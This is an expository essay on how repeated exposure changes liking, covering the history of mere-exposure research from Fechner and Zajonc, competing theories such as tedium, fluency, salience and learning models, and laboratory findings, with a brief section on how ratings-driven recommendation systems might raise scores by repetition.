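# How repeated exposure, familiarity and acquired taste change what audiences like

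## Exposure, familiarity and taste: the basic concepts

People often come to like things they encounter repeatedly, and sometimes they tire of them. Psychologists have studied both changes since the nineteenth century, using nonsense words, photographs, paintings and often music. Their best-known finding is the mere exposure effect, a rise in liking that comes from repeated exposure alone, without any reward, argument or pairing with something pleasant. The name comes from *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (1968), a monograph by the social psychologist Robert Zajonc.

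A woman hears a song on the radio and dislikes it, but the station plays it most mornings, and by the tenth hearing she likes it. Each hearing is an exposure, an occasion on which a person sees or hears a work, whether or not she chose to, so a song overheard from a shop counts. Liking is how favourably she rates the song. Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman (2004) observe that researchers seldom ask people to judge beauty. They mostly ask about pleasantness, liking or preference, believing that these simpler judgments draw on the same basic processes as judgments of beauty.

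Familiarity is the sense of having met something, or something like it, before. Recognition is stricter and requires the listener to correctly identify a particular song as one she has heard. She can have either without much of the other. A new single may feel familiar because it resembles the band's last three, and she may fail to recognise a tune that played in the background ten times while she talked. Style familiarity is her prior experience of similar works. Someone who grew up with flamenco has a lot of style familiarity with a flamenco song even if she has had no exposure to the song itself.

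Exposure can also be more or less active. Across the six experiments in *Mental Rehearsal Increases Liking for Repeatedly Exposed Stimuli*, people's liking for letters, invented words and abstract images rose more when they rehearsed the items in their heads. If the same holds for songs, a listener who hums a song on the way to work will come to like it more than the number of plays would suggest.

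### What changed by the tenth hearing

At least four things may have changed. Two of them are her liking for this song, which went up, and her liking for its style, which may have gone up too. If she does like the style more, she would now give a higher first rating to a different song of the same kind. We can only find this out by having her rate a new song, because her opinion of the old one mixes the two. In 1968, Zajonc listed whether exposure to one thing improves attitudes to similar things as a question for future research.

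She also knows the song better, including where the chorus comes and most of the words. Knowledge can increase while liking stays the same or falls, as when people learn to sing an advertising jingle they hate. Her behaviour may have changed too. She might turn the volume up, let the song run to its end, or look for it and play it.

Ratings, completed plays and return visits have different causes, though people who measure audiences often treat them as measures of the same thing. A rating is an answer to a question and takes almost no effort to give. A listener may play a song to the end because she enjoys it or because her phone is in another room, and she may finish a bad thriller to learn who did it. Whether she returns to a song depends on what else is available, whether she remembers the title, and whether she has had enough of it for now. She may give a song top marks but not play it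 for a month because she knows it by heart, or go back every day to a playlist she considers mediocre because its tempo suits running.

How much people explore something can be a poor guide to how much they like it. In an early study, Albert Harrison, then a doctoral student at Michigan, measured how much one group of people liked a set of items and how much another group explored the same items. The better-liked items tended to be explored less. Zajonc reports correlations of −.69 for nonsense words, −.69 for Chinese characters and −.60 for photographs of men's faces. His explanation was that people and animals attend to a new thing partly to find out whether it is dangerous. Because the measures came from separate groups, the correlations describe items and cannot show how liking and exploration are related within one person.

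Exposure was also associated with other behaviour. Becknell, Wilson and Baird (1963) showed women slides of nonsense syllables, some more often than others, then offered them boxes of nylon stockings in pairs, with the syllables as brand names. The women tended to choose the box with the syllable they had seen more often. At the end of a long series of sessions in 1937, Abraham Maslow asked whether anyone wanted to change seats, and nobody did, perhaps because they liked their seats or perhaps only out of habit.

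### From Fechner to Zajonc

The idea that exposure changes liking is much older than the experiments that won it acceptance. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Aesthetics*, the first thorough account of that field, which studies taste and beauty by observation and experiment, is Gustav Fechner's *Vorschule der Aesthetik* of 1876. Fechner remarked that people can get used to ugly things and grow tired of the most beautiful ones. In 1910 the psychologist Edward Titchener described a "glow of warmth" that people feel in the presence of something familiar, and he thought this feeling led them to prefer it. Later experimenters found that liking could rise even for items that people could not recognise, which is strong evidence against his explanation. This is also why exposure, which is an event, is kept separate from familiarity, which is a feeling about it.

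Most of the early data came from studies of music. In 1903 Max Meyer played his students pieces of oriental music 12 to 15 times in succession, and most of them liked the last playing better than the first. One student, H. T. Moore, said he "became more used to the successive chords". Twenty years later Moore and a colleague played jazz and classical records to students once a week for 25 weeks. The students came to like the classical records more, but their liking for the jazz did not change. Zajonc, who collected these studies, thought their results were fairly consistent but their methods weak. The experimenter was usually the class's instructor and often announced his preferences beforehand. Students called out their answers in front of one another, and hardly anyone varied which pieces were repeated most.

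Zajonc defined "mere" exposure as a condition that "just makes the given stimulus accessible to the individual's perception". This restriction matters because repetition in ordinary life rarely happens without other influences. If the woman with the radio first danced to her song with someone she was fond of, that pairing might explain why her feelings about it changed, and psychologists would call this evaluative conditioning. Zajonc noted that advertisers believed in repetition but almost never relied on it alone, since they always showed the product next to something attractive.

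### Why word counts and roses cannot settle it

The 1968 monograph rests on two kinds of correlation and two kinds of experiment. Zajonc (1965) had already set out all four in a technical report, *The Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*.

The first correlations are between how often words are used and how favourable their meanings are. Zajonc asked 100 students which word in each of 154 pairs of opposites had the more favourable meaning, then looked up how often each word occurred in a standard count of printed English. In all but 28 pairs, the preferred word was also the more common one. For example, "happiness" occurred 761 times and "unhappiness" 49 times. In a separate list of 555 adjectives for describing people, the correlation between how likeable each adjective made a person sound and the logarithm of its frequency was .83.

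Zajonc found the same pattern in attitudes to the things that words stand for. High-school students ranked ten countries by how much they liked them, others rated trees, fruits, vegetables and flowers, and university students ranked cities as places to live. In every category, the rank correlation between preference and the frequency of the name was between .81 and .89. For seven vegetables, Zajonc had a better measure of exposure than name frequency, the tonnage produced by American farms, and its correlation with preference was .96.

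These correlations do not show that exposure causes liking. Zajonc gave the example of roses, which people may like because so many grow around them, or which growers may plant in large numbers because people like them. A correlation can also come from some other difference between the items. English forms many unfavourable words by adding a prefix to a favourable one, as in "unhappy" or "dishonest", so it has more unfavourable words than favourable ones. Speakers spread their complaints over this larger vocabulary and use each unfavourable word less, whatever they feel about it. Letters of the alphabet are better evidence for an effect of exposure, since people prefer the look of common letters and nobody supposes that English uses "e" so often because readers enjoy its shape. But this argument rests on plausibility and covers only 26 letters.

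### What the experiments added

To show that exposure changes liking, an experimenter has to control who sees what, and how often. Johnson, Thomson and Frincke tried this in 1960 with nonsense words, which people rated as better in meaning after repeated showings. Their design was flawed because every participant saw a given word the same number of times. "Jandara" always appeared ten times and "mecburi" once, so people may have rated "jandara" higher because it sounds nicer.

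Zajonc removed the flaw by rotating which words people saw most often. He told 72 people, one at a time, that they were learning to pronounce foreign words, and showed them cards with invented "Turkish" words for about two seconds each. Each person saw two of the twelve words 25 times, two 10 times, two 5 times, two twice, two once and two never, 86 showings in all. He then said that the words were adjectives and asked people to guess, from 0 to 6, how good a thing each one meant. Each word was assigned to each frequency for the same number of people, so neither its sound nor anyone's prior taste could produce a difference in ratings between 25 showings and none.

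Zajonc then replaced the words with Chinese-like characters that participants only looked at, because reading a word aloud gets easier with practice and that ease might have explained the results. In another variation, he used yearbook photographs of male students and asked participants how much they might like each man.

| Items (12 of each) | What participants did | What they rated | Never seen | Seen 25 times | Items rated higher when seen more often |
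|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented words | Read aloud | Goodness of meaning | 2.56 | 3.61 | 12 |
| Chinese-like characters | Looked | Goodness of meaning | 2.67 | 3.78 | 11 |
| Photographs of men | Looked | How much they might like him | 2.79 | 3.61 | 9 |

The neutral point of the scale is 3, so repetition moved each set from slightly unfavourable to slightly favourable, a shift of about one point on the seven-point scale. Only the photograph ratings measure liking directly. For the other two sets, participants had to guess a meaning without any evidence, and they may have used a vague sense of familiarity as a clue.

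The curve flattened quickly. Ratings rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, *n*, so that rating ≈ *a* + *b* log₁₀ *n*. Going from 1 exposure to 10 then adds *b*, while going from 1,000 to 1,010 adds about 0.004 *b*, which no experiment of this size could detect. Zajonc used this reasoning to explain why Amster and Glasman had found no effect when they repeated ordinary English words that their participants had already met thousands of times. If the formula holds for music, most of the rise in the woman's liking for the song comes in the first dozen plays, and hearing a hit she has known since childhood again adds almost nothing to how much she likes it.

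The relationship between exposure and liking may not hold at high numbers of exposures. Zajonc stopped at 25 exposures and expected that it might break down at some point. Sluckin (1983) suggested that liking may rise only at low levels of exposure and decline at higher ones, a pattern later writers call an inverted U.

### When someone is paid for the response

An audience-rewarded system selects or generates works. Its own learning procedure or its operators adjust it to raise measured audience response, such as ratings, plays or watch time. A radio station that drops songs when listeners switch off is a slow example in which people make the adjustments. A streaming service's recommendation program adjusts its selections for each listener separately. A program can also compose the songs itself and learn from their ratings.

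Suppose the average rating on such a service climbs from 3.0 in January to 3.6 in June. The songs may have improved, or the listeners may have grown used to the kind of song the service plays. Either way, the measured response and the reward rise by the same amount. Two further measurements would separate the explanations. One is to play June's songs to people like the January listeners who have not used the service since. If they also give 3.6, the songs are better by January's standard. The other is to play January's songs to the June listeners, choosing songs they have not heard, because earlier exposure to those particular songs would inflate the ratings. If newcomers rate June's songs at 3.0 while the June listeners now rate January's at 3.6, the change in the audience explains the rise.

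Better songs will also please new listeners, whereas a change in the audience affects only the people who underwent it and may fade when the repetition stops. If a system earns as much from repeating an ordinary song as from finding a good one, there is no financial reason to find the good one, and repetition is usually cheaper. Changing the audience can still serve it well, because some kinds of work put most people off at first and reward them later. A listener who has acquired the taste may hear things that a newcomer misses, but ratings alone cannot distinguish that listener from one who has merely stopped minding the work.

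Different kinds of experiments address different parts of this problem. Laboratory experiments with shapes, words and faces can show that repetition causes a change in liking, but they last only an hour or so and participants care little about the items. Experiments with music come closer to the case of the woman and her radio, but the experimenter still picks the song and the listener cannot switch it off. Experiments that repeatedly show people both good and bad paintings test whether quality limits the effect of exposure. To find out whether liking spreads to a style or formula, meaning the features shared by many works that differ on the surface, researchers have to present new works with those features.

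Studies that follow people for months or years can detect lasting changes in taste, but researchers cannot control what else happens in those people's lives. Streaming records cover real choices by very large audiences, but listeners replay what they already like, so it is hard to tell whether repetition increased their liking. Advertising trials can avoid this problem when the advertiser decides at random who sees what. Simulations let a researcher follow a system and a changing audience through thousands of rounds, but their results are only as good as the rule for how the simulated listeners' tastes change.

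## Theories of why repetition changes liking

To explain the mere exposure effect, psychologists have proposed that repetition makes a person less wary of a thing, that it excites or confuses her less, that she takes it in more easily, that it stands out more, or that she learns to predict it. More than one of these explanations may be true. They all predict that liking will rise over the first few exposures, so Zajonc's results alone aren't enough to choose between them. Their predictions differ when repetition continues for longer, when days pass between exposures, when the work is complex, and when the works around it appear just as often.

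### Wariness of the new

Zajonc's own explanation is that people evolved to be wary of anything new, even harmless things, because it might be dangerous. Each exposure that ends without harm reduces this unease, and liking rises as the unease fades. *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure* (Mrkva and Van Boven, 2020) lists Berlyne and Harrison among others who gave similar explanations.

Sheldon (1969) found a similar pattern in animals given a choice between a familiar source of stimulation and a comparable new one. On their first exposure they preferred the familiar source, but once they were used to the surroundings they preferred the new one. When Sheldon then increased the amount of new stimulation, their preference tended to shift back toward the familiar source. How wary an animal is of one new thing seems to depend on how much else is new at the time.

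On this account, liking should rise quickly and then level off once the fear is gone, much as it does in Zajonc's logarithmic curve. Nothing in the account would make liking fall again. The time between exposures should matter little unless wariness returns during it. The account gives no definite prediction about complexity, although a complicated thing might take longer to recognise as harmless.

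If exposure works by removing unease, it should raise liking most for the things that cause the most unease. Yet Mrkva and Van Boven point to earlier research in which exposure raised liking more for neutral and positive items than for negative ones. A defender of the theory could answer that novelty is only one reason for disliking something, since a photograph of a wound is still unpleasant after its novelty has gone. I think this answer is fair, but it limits the theory to dislike caused by novelty. Wariness can explain why the woman in the earlier example came to like her song if she had disliked it because it sounded strange, but not if she had disliked it because the singer whines.

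### The Wundt curve and preferred complexity

Daniel Berlyne, who revived experimental aesthetics in the 1960s and 1970s, thought that pleasure depended on properties he called collative variables, which include novelty, complexity and uncertainty. Chamberlain also lists order and ambiguity, and *A dynamically minimalist cognitive explanation of musical preference* (Schubert, Hargreaves and North, 2014) treats familiarity as another. The word "collative" refers to comparison. To find a song novel, a listener has to compare it with songs she has heard before, and to find it complex she has to compare its parts with one another. A song's novelty, unlike its loudness, can therefore differ between listeners in the same room.

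Berlyne argued that collative variables raise arousal, meaning how alert and stirred up a person is, and that pleasure follows arousal along an inverted U, known as the Wundt curve after the nineteenth-century psychologist Wilhelm Wundt. Berlyne explained this shape by two opposed brain systems. A reward system responds to mild arousal and soon reaches its limit, while an aversion system needs more arousal to respond but eventually becomes stronger. Subtracting aversion from reward gives a curve that starts near zero, rises to a peak and then drops into displeasure.

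The evidence for the inverted-U curve depends on what researchers ask listeners to rate. In one experiment in *Berlyne Revisited*, 77 women who were not musicians rated 92 musical excerpts of 15 seconds each. Complexity and arousal were closely correlated (above .85), as Berlyne would have expected. After the researchers controlled for familiarity, ratings of beauty followed an inverted U as complexity increased. Ratings of pleasantness fell with complexity (a correlation of −.26), while ratings of liking rose (.29).

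North and Hargreaves (1995) explain that, according to the theory, repeated exposure makes a piece of music more familiar and so reduces its subjective complexity, or how complex it seems to the listener. The notes stay the same, but the listener can now group them into phrases and anticipate the chorus.

Suppose a listener likes songs best when they feel like a 4 on a scale of complexity, and each hearing makes a song feel 10 per cent simpler. A song that starts at 3 is already too simple, and repetition makes it duller. A song that starts at 8 is too complex for her at first, feels like a 4 after about seven hearings, and then becomes too simple. On a first hearing, her favourite would be a song that starts at 4. After five hearings of every song, it would be one that started at about 6.8, because 6.8 × 0.9⁵ is about 4.

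Repetition should lead listeners to prefer more complex songs, though the level of perceived complexity they like best should stay the same. *Relationship Between Complexity and Liking as a Function of Expertise* describes this as the prevailing view in experimental aesthetics, and notes that the prediction depends on whether researchers measure objective or perceived complexity. The preferred level should rise if they count chords and stay the same if they ask listeners how complex the music sounds.

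The argument might also apply to a whole style. If hearing a lot of bebop makes all bebop seem simpler, a listener should come to prefer more intricate bebop, including pieces she has never heard. This would explain why she and a newcomer disagree about the same record.

Hargreaves (1984) used the theory to predict that repetition would increase liking for avant-garde jazz, which is complex, and reduce liking for easy-listening music, which is simple. Some later tests have not supported this, including Madison and Schiölde's *Repeated Listening Increases the Liking for Music Regardless of Its Complexity* (2017).

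### Two factors: habituation and tedium

Berlyne also proposed a two-process theory, which David Stang developed. In this theory, habituation, or getting used to something, raises liking. Most of this increase comes in the first few exposures because there is soon little left to get used to. Tedium lowers liking and keeps building as long as the repetition continues. Liking at any point is the sum of the two effects. *The Mere Exposure Effect in the Domain of Haptics* adds that simple material should need fewer exposures than complex material to reach peak liking.

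An invented formula shows how the processes combine. Let *n* be the number of exposures, and suppose that

liking = 2(1 − e^(−0.3*n*)) − 0.05*n*

where liking starts at zero. The 2 is the most that habituation can ever add. The 0.3 sets its speed, and with this value each exposure delivers about a quarter of the gain that remains. The 0.05 is the tedium that every exposure adds.

Liking peaks when one more exposure would add as much tedium as habituation. That happens when 0.6e^(−0.3*n*) = 0.05, which gives *n* = ln(12)/0.3, or about 8.3 exposures. If the exposures are a few days apart and the time to recover halves the tedium each one adds, 0.05 becomes 0.025 and the peak moves to ln(24)/0.3, or about 10.6 exposures.

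| Exposures | Liking, tedium of 0.05 each | Liking, tedium of 0.025 each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 1.04 | 1.11 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 1.62 |
| 11 | 1.38 | 1.65 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 40 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Spacing delays the peak in liking only modestly, from about 8 exposures to 10 or 11, but it matters much more at 40 exposures. By then, a listener whose tedium builds faster is back to her initial level of liking, and further exposures lower it from there. A listener whose tedium builds more slowly has kept more than half of her gain. An experiment that stopped at five exposures would show almost no benefit from spacing.

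Spacing might also slow habituation, if the listener forgets some of the song between hearings. If both rates halve, liking reaches the same peak but takes about 17 exposures to get there. A complex work might behave the same way even without gaps, because it takes longer to get used to and longer to tire of. If complexity slowed only habituation, liking would peak after about 12 exposures, at 1.07 instead of 1.42.

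The two-factor theory explains the inverted U differently from the theory based on perceived complexity, though people often confuse them because Berlyne is associated with both. A break from the song would help to tell them apart. Suppose the woman tires of her song and hears it again after avoiding it for a year. If tedium fades faster than knowledge, the two-factor theory implies that she will like it nearly as much as she would have without the tedium. If she tired of it because it had come to seem too simple, the break should help only to the extent that she has forgotten it.

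The formula has three adjustable numbers, so a researcher can fit it to a curve that rises, falls or does one after the other. This flexibility is useful, but a good fit tests the theory only if the researcher measures boredom separately or predicts the peak beforehand. *The Mere Exposure Effect in the Domain of Haptics* adds that the two-factor model cannot explain effects of learning that people are unaware of. Robert Bornstein and Paul D'Agostino therefore proposed a modified version, in which repetition makes a thing easier to perceive and that ease leads people to rate it higher.

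### Processing fluency and its misreading

Processing fluency is how easily the mind takes something in. *Aesthetic Pleasure versus Aesthetic Interest* describes the theory of Reber and colleagues, in which a thing's appearance and a person's past experience with it determine how easily she processes it. Easy processing gives her a slight, immediate good feeling. When asked for her opinion, she draws on that feeling and rates the thing more highly, unless she attributes the feeling to something else.

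*Fluency, prediction and motivation* suggests that ease of processing feels good because it reflects a favourable state of the person, such as low effort or progress towards a goal, and a favourable state of the world, such as the presence of something familiar. The first evidence for the theory came from experiments that did not rely on repetition but made simple pictures easier or harder to see, for example by changing their contrast or how long they appeared. People liked the easier ones more. They also like names more when they are easy to pronounce, and items that are easy to process increase activity in the muscle that produces a smile.

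Psychologists disagree about whether ease of processing is pleasant in itself. Reber and colleagues think it is. In Bornstein and D'Agostino's fluency/attribution model, people notice that something is easy to process and look for a reason. If they have just been asked how much they like it, they may attribute the ease to liking. If they remember seeing it ten times that morning, they can attribute the ease to that instead, and their rating should rise less. The model therefore implies that repetition has a larger effect when people are unaware of the exposures. Mrkva and Van Boven cite more recent experiments that found the opposite, with the effect smaller or absent when people were unaware.

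If the ease of taking in a familiar work is pleasant in itself, liking should level off once the work cannot get any easier. If people instead mistake that ease for liking, heavy repetition can backfire, because it makes the source of the ease obvious. Spacing out the exposures would then help by making the source less obvious. Either way, complex works have more to gain from repetition, because a simple tune is nearly as easy to follow on the first hearing as on the tenth.

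Addante and Leynes (2016), in *Neurophysiological evidence that perceptions of fluency produce mere exposure effects*, tested the theory that fluency, or ease of processing, explains mere exposure by changing how clearly people could see pictures of products. When clarity stayed constant from one picture to the next, people liked products they had seen before more than new ones. When clarity varied at random, they liked clear pictures more than blurry ones and no longer preferred the products they had seen before. Having seen a product before makes its picture slightly easier to process, and people may have noticed this only when nothing else made some pictures much easier than others. The results support a role for fluency in mere exposure and suggest that people judge ease by comparison.

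*Aesthetic Pleasure versus Aesthetic Interest* argues that the theory fails to explain why people are sometimes drawn to things that are novel and therefore hard to process. Later versions of the theory account for expectations, since something can be easier to process than expected, and for people who value difficulty because they want to learn. These changes make the theory more realistic, but they also make it harder to predict which way an experiment should turn out.

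Another difficulty is measuring ease without asking people about it. López and Triesch (2026), in *Beauty is in the ELBO of the Beholder*, did so with variational autoencoders, neural networks that compress an image into a short code and then rebuild the image from the code. They called the error in the rebuilt image the distortion, and the distance between the code and the codes the network expects the rate. The evidence lower bound, or ELBO, is highest when distortion and rate together are lowest:

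−ELBO = distortion + rate

López and Triesch treated a face with a high ELBO as easy to process. They trained 12 networks on four collections of photographs, without any information about attractiveness, and tested them on 597 new faces that people had rated. The correlation between attractiveness and ELBO was between .24 and .32 in every network, and it was positive within each of the eight demographic groups. Ease defined this way therefore accounts for at most about a tenth of the variation in the ratings. A measure fitted to the ratings predicted the ratings of other faces better, with a correlation of about .53. The networks learned about faces in general and did not see the test faces repeatedly, so the result is closer to style familiarity than to mere exposure.

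*Less is more* offers another measure of processing ease, the energy that the visual system uses. It relates greater liking to lower energy use, which may explain why people like very complex images less. But in one of Berlyne's studies, repeating simple images made them less pleasant, even though they presumably took less energy to process. The proposed explanation is that repetition may cause tedium while also reducing energy use, so even a direct measure of ease would still need a theory of boredom alongside it.

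Schubert and colleagues give a related explanation for music. Hearing a piece forms a mental representation of it, and hearing it again activates that representation and others connected with it. They suppose that this activation is pleasant in itself, as long as the listener is attending to the music as music. A song first heard with friends around a campfire becomes connected with the friends and the fire, so hearing it later activates more representations and gives more pleasure. This account can readily explain why liking spreads to a performer or a style. However, if more activation always gives more pleasure, the account has difficulty explaining why people tire of songs.

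### Salience and relative exposure

The explanations so far start from how many times a person has encountered something. Mrkva and Van Boven think liking depends on how often the person has encountered it compared with the things around it, an explanation they call the salience account. Salience is how much something stands out from its surroundings. A dull blue dress is salient on a rack of bright red ones but not on a rack of blue ones.

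In a typical experiment, some items appear nine times and others once, so the frequent items stand out. People then like them more, perhaps because they associate things that stand out with themselves and mentally rehearse them more. This fits the experiments in which mental rehearsal increased liking.

To see whether relative exposure mattered, Mrkva and Van Boven compared earlier experiments in which people saw Chinese characters nine times and rated them from −3 to 3. The average rating was 0.77 when other characters in the slideshow appeared three times, 0.20 when others appeared 81 times, and −0.02 when others appeared 243 times. These figures come from different experiments, which they acknowledge may have differed in other ways. They then ran an experiment that varied relative and absolute exposure separately. Items shown nine times were better liked when the other items appeared less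 often, and absolute exposure had no significant effect.

If a radio station plays 40 songs ten times a week each, and liking depends on absolute exposure, listeners should come to like all 40 more. If liking depends entirely on salience, they should like none of them more, because none stands out. In that case, the station could raise liking for one song by playing it more or by playing the others less. Mrkva and Van Boven claim only that salience explains part of the effect, so the actual result may fall between these two predictions. Their account also fits a meta-analysis in which exposure had a clear effect when different items shared a slideshow, but no significant effect when each item had its own.

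The salience account differs from the others in what it predicts for works that people dislike. Mrkva and Van Boven expect relative exposure both to raise liking and to make opinions more extreme. Both effects increase a listener's liking for a song she already likes, but they oppose each other when she dislikes it, so repetition might then raise her liking a little, leave it unchanged or lower it. *The Behavioural Economics of Music*, a review, offers some support for this, describing a study in which repetition increased liking for emotionally positive music and disliking for emotionally negative music.

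Frequent exposure does not always make an item stand out. A single new item among many familiar ones stands out as the exception, and so does a new item that breaks a long run of repeats. On this account, a song can lose its advantage without becoming boring if a newer song stands out more. I can find no definite prediction in the theory about gaps between exposures or about complexity.

### Learning and prediction

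A final group of theories treats pleasure as a sign that the mind is learning to predict the world. According to *Beauty and Uncertainty as Transformative Factors*, several of them propose that liking comes from moving from high to low uncertainty. In one version, the value of a thing depends on how quickly a person is learning from it. Something already known offers nothing to learn, and pure noise cannot be learned, so people should prefer something in between. They should also tire of a work once they have learned it.

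Music can please listeners by meeting their expectations or by surprising them. Starr (2023), in *Aesthetic experience models human learning*, describes research on chord sequences from pop songs in which people took great pleasure in an unexpected chord when they had been confident about what was coming. A surprise is most informative when it corrects a firm expectation. People who have not learned a style have no firm expectations, which may be why new kinds of music often sound wrong.

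Brielmann and Dayan (2021), in *A computational model of aesthetic value*, put fluency and learning into one equation. They assume that a person's perceptual system holds a model of the world, made up of probabilities for the features she might encounter. In outline, the value of an experience is

value = *w*ᵣ × *r* + *w*ᵥ × Δ*V*

where *r* is the immediate sensory reward, Δ*V* is the change in expected future reward, and the two *w*s are weights that determine how much each counts.

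The immediate reward, *r*, is the logarithm of the probability that the person's current model gives to what she is seeing or hearing. Probable things are easy to process, so *r* represents processing fluency. *V* is how well the model is prepared for the future. Brielmann and Dayan calculate it as a constant minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how far the model is from the distribution of things she expects to meet in the long run. If an experience brings the model closer to that distribution, Δ*V* is positive and she gets some reward. Each experience also moves the centre of the model towards whatever she has just met, so the next encounter with it is easier to process.

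In an invented example of repeated listening, each song has one feature, a number for how unusual its harmony is. The listener's model is centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the song is at 4, and the music she expects to hear in future is centred on 5 with the same spread. Each hearing moves her model a fifth of the remaining way towards the song. Leaving out constants, *r* is minus half the squared distance between her model and the song, and *V* is minus half the squared distance between her model and the music she expects. Future reward counts double.

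| Hearing | Ease now (*r*) | Learning (2 × Δ*V*) | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −8.00 | 7.36 | −0.64 |
| 3 | −3.28 | 3.38 | 0.11 |
| 6 | −0.86 | 1.14 | 0.28 |
| 10 | −0.14 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

With each hearing, the music becomes easier to process and the listener learns less from it. Value rises while the gain in ease outpaces the loss of learning, peaks on the sixth hearing and then falls as the learning runs out. This produces an inverted U without a separate process of tedium. Boredom here is only the loss of the learning reward, so value settles above its level at the first hearing, whereas in the two-factor example it eventually drops below that level.

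The peak depends on what the listener expects. If the music she expects is centred on 4, where the song is, and the other numbers stay the same, the song's value rises to a plateau and never falls. Brielmann and Dayan assume that these long-run expectations are stable, which is reasonable for an hour in a laboratory but less so for someone who gets most of her music from one service. If the service plays a single style for months, she has good reason to expect more of it, and learning that style becomes more valuable to her. The model can represent this only if the expected distribution is allowed to change.

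Brielmann and Dayan fitted a simple version of the model to ratings of patterns varying in symmetry and complexity, which Tinio and Leder (2009) had collected after heavy familiarisation. Starr says that the model can produce the inverted U, but that Brielmann and Dayan did not design it for pleasures of content, such as theme, character and plot. Its application to wallpaper or a chord sequence is clearer than its application to a novel. *A Theoretical Framework for How We Learn Aesthetic Values* also makes learning a large part of aesthetic value, but uses reinforcement learning, in which rewards gradually change how much a person values something.

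### Where the predictions differ

Some of these predictions come from the theories' proponents, and I inferred the others from the causal steps above. In the table, "unclear" means that the theory is compatible with more than one result.

| Theory | Very many repetitions | Gaps between exposures | Complex works | Other works repeated equally often | Works disliked at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
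| Reduced wariness | Liking levels off | Little effect | Unclear | No effect | Rise if the dislike came from novelty |
| Falling perceived complexity | Liking peaks, then falls | Slow the change if the person forgets | Rise for longer than simple works | Unclear | Rise if they seemed too complex, fall if too simple |
| Habituation and tedium | Liking peaks, then falls, perhaps below its starting level | Later and higher peak if tedium fades | Later peak | May help by separating the repeats | Unclear |
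| Fluency, pleasant in itself | Liking levels off | Unclear | Gain more than simple works | Smaller effect if people judge ease by comparison | Rise |
| Fluency misread as liking | Liking falls if people notice the cause | Help by hiding the cause | Gain more than simple works | Smaller effect if people judge ease by comparison | Rise while the cause goes unnoticed |
| Salience | Liking holds while the work stands out | Unclear | Unclear | Effect disappears | Little gain, or greater dislike |
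| Brielmann and Dayan's model | Liking levels off, or peaks and settles lower | No effect unless the person forgets | Unclear | Depends on how they change her model | Rise as the work becomes easier to process |

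## Experiments with shapes, words and faces

Most evidence about mere exposure comes from short experiments with things that nobody feels strongly about, such as invented words, foreign characters, abstract shapes and photographs of strangers. Zajonc established the basic procedure in 1968, and later researchers changed one part of it at a time to find out how much exposure increases liking, when the increase stops, and when there is no increase at all.

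### The standard experiment

Mrkva and Van Boven's first test of their salience account closely followed the usual procedure. They recruited 116 American adults online, 100 of whom watched all three slideshows: one of Chinese characters, one of Turkish words and one of pieces of an abstract painting. Each slideshow used a set of eight items, randomly assigned so that two appeared nine times, two appeared three times and four did not appear. The 24 slides ran in random order for one second each. Mrkva and Van Boven told participants that the study was about memory, and afterwards asked them to rate all eight items from −3 (dislike) to 3 (like).

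The average rating was −0.28 for items people had not seen, 0.05 for items they had seen three times and 0.30 for items they had seen nine times. From no showings to nine, the average rose by 0.58 of a point, or about 0.4 standard deviations (the usual measure of how widely ratings vary).

This procedure rules out several other explanations. Items are assigned to frequencies at random, which serves the same purpose as Zajonc's rotation of words, so neither an item's looks nor people's earlier liking for it can produce the rise. Because each person rates items at every frequency, a generous rater raises all the averages equally. Nothing pleasant accompanies the items, so evaluative conditioning can't explain the result. Some people might guess that the researchers expect repetition to raise liking and adjust their ratings to match, so Mrkva and Van Boven asked participants what they thought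 the study was about. Four guessed correctly, and the result held without them.

The procedure doesn't rule out other explanations. It can't separate how often an item appears from how much it stands out. People may notice that an item is common and conclude that it is probably good. They also rate the items only minutes after the slideshow, so the ratings don't show whether the liking lasts.

Mrkva and Van Boven also asked people how much each item had stood out, how easy it was to process and how uneasy it made them feel. Exposure changed all three in the direction that the salience, fluency and wariness theories predict. Nine showings raised ratings of ease from 3.80 to 4.33 on a seven-point scale and lowered unease from 2.00 to 1.77 on a five-point scale. In their statistical model, salience accounted for about three times as much of the rise in liking as either ease or unease did. I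 would treat that comparison cautiously, because people had to rate how much an item stood out in a slideshow even when it had not been in the slideshow, which almost guarantees low scores for unseen items. Better evidence comes from a later experiment, in which they made one item stand out by showing it in a different shade of grey from the others, and people liked it more.

### The size and shape of the effect

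In 1989 Robert Bornstein published a meta-analysis, or statistical summary, of 208 experiments from the twenty years after Zajonc's monograph. The average correlation between exposure and liking was .26, so exposure accounted for about 7 per cent (.26 squared) of the variation in ratings, and the rest came from the items, the people and chance.

If half the ratings in an experiment are of items people have seen often and half are of items they have never seen, a correlation of .26 means the familiar items score about 0.54 standard deviations higher on average. A random rating of a familiar item would be higher than a random rating of an unfamiliar one about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. An effect of this size would be easy to see in the average rating of a large audience, but would help little in predicting what one listener thinks of one song.

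An average correlation does not reveal whether liking goes on rising. Montoya, Horton and colleagues (2017), in *A re-examination of the mere exposure effect*, looked at the shape of the relationship, using 268 curves from 81 articles. They found a positive slope and a negative quadratic term. In outline, with *n* for the number of exposures, this means

liking = *a* + *bn* − *cn*²

where *b* and *c* are both positive. Liking rises at first because *bn* is larger than *cn*², but each exposure adds less than the one before, and the curve turns down after *b*/2*c* exposures. Montoya and colleagues describe this as consistent with an inverted U. They found it under some conditions and not others.

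| Condition | Inverted U | No clear inverted U |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of item | Things people see | Sounds |
| Length of each exposure | Under 10 seconds, or over a minute | From 10 seconds to a minute |
| Sequence | Several items mixed together, and one item alone | – |
| Time of rating | After all the items have appeared | While items are still appearing |

Montoya and colleagues explicitly state the exception for sounds, and experiments with music are the best way to examine it. Their list of conditions omits the other two entries in the last column.

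A negative quadratic term does not by itself show that people tire of an item. Zajonc's logarithmic curve keeps rising, but the parabola that best fits it at the frequencies he used (1, 2, 5, 10 and 25 exposures) has a negative quadratic term and peaks at about 20 exposures. A parabola has to turn down somewhere, so it will suggest a decline whenever gains shrink fast enough. To show tedium, a researcher has to find lower ratings after many exposures than after fewer.

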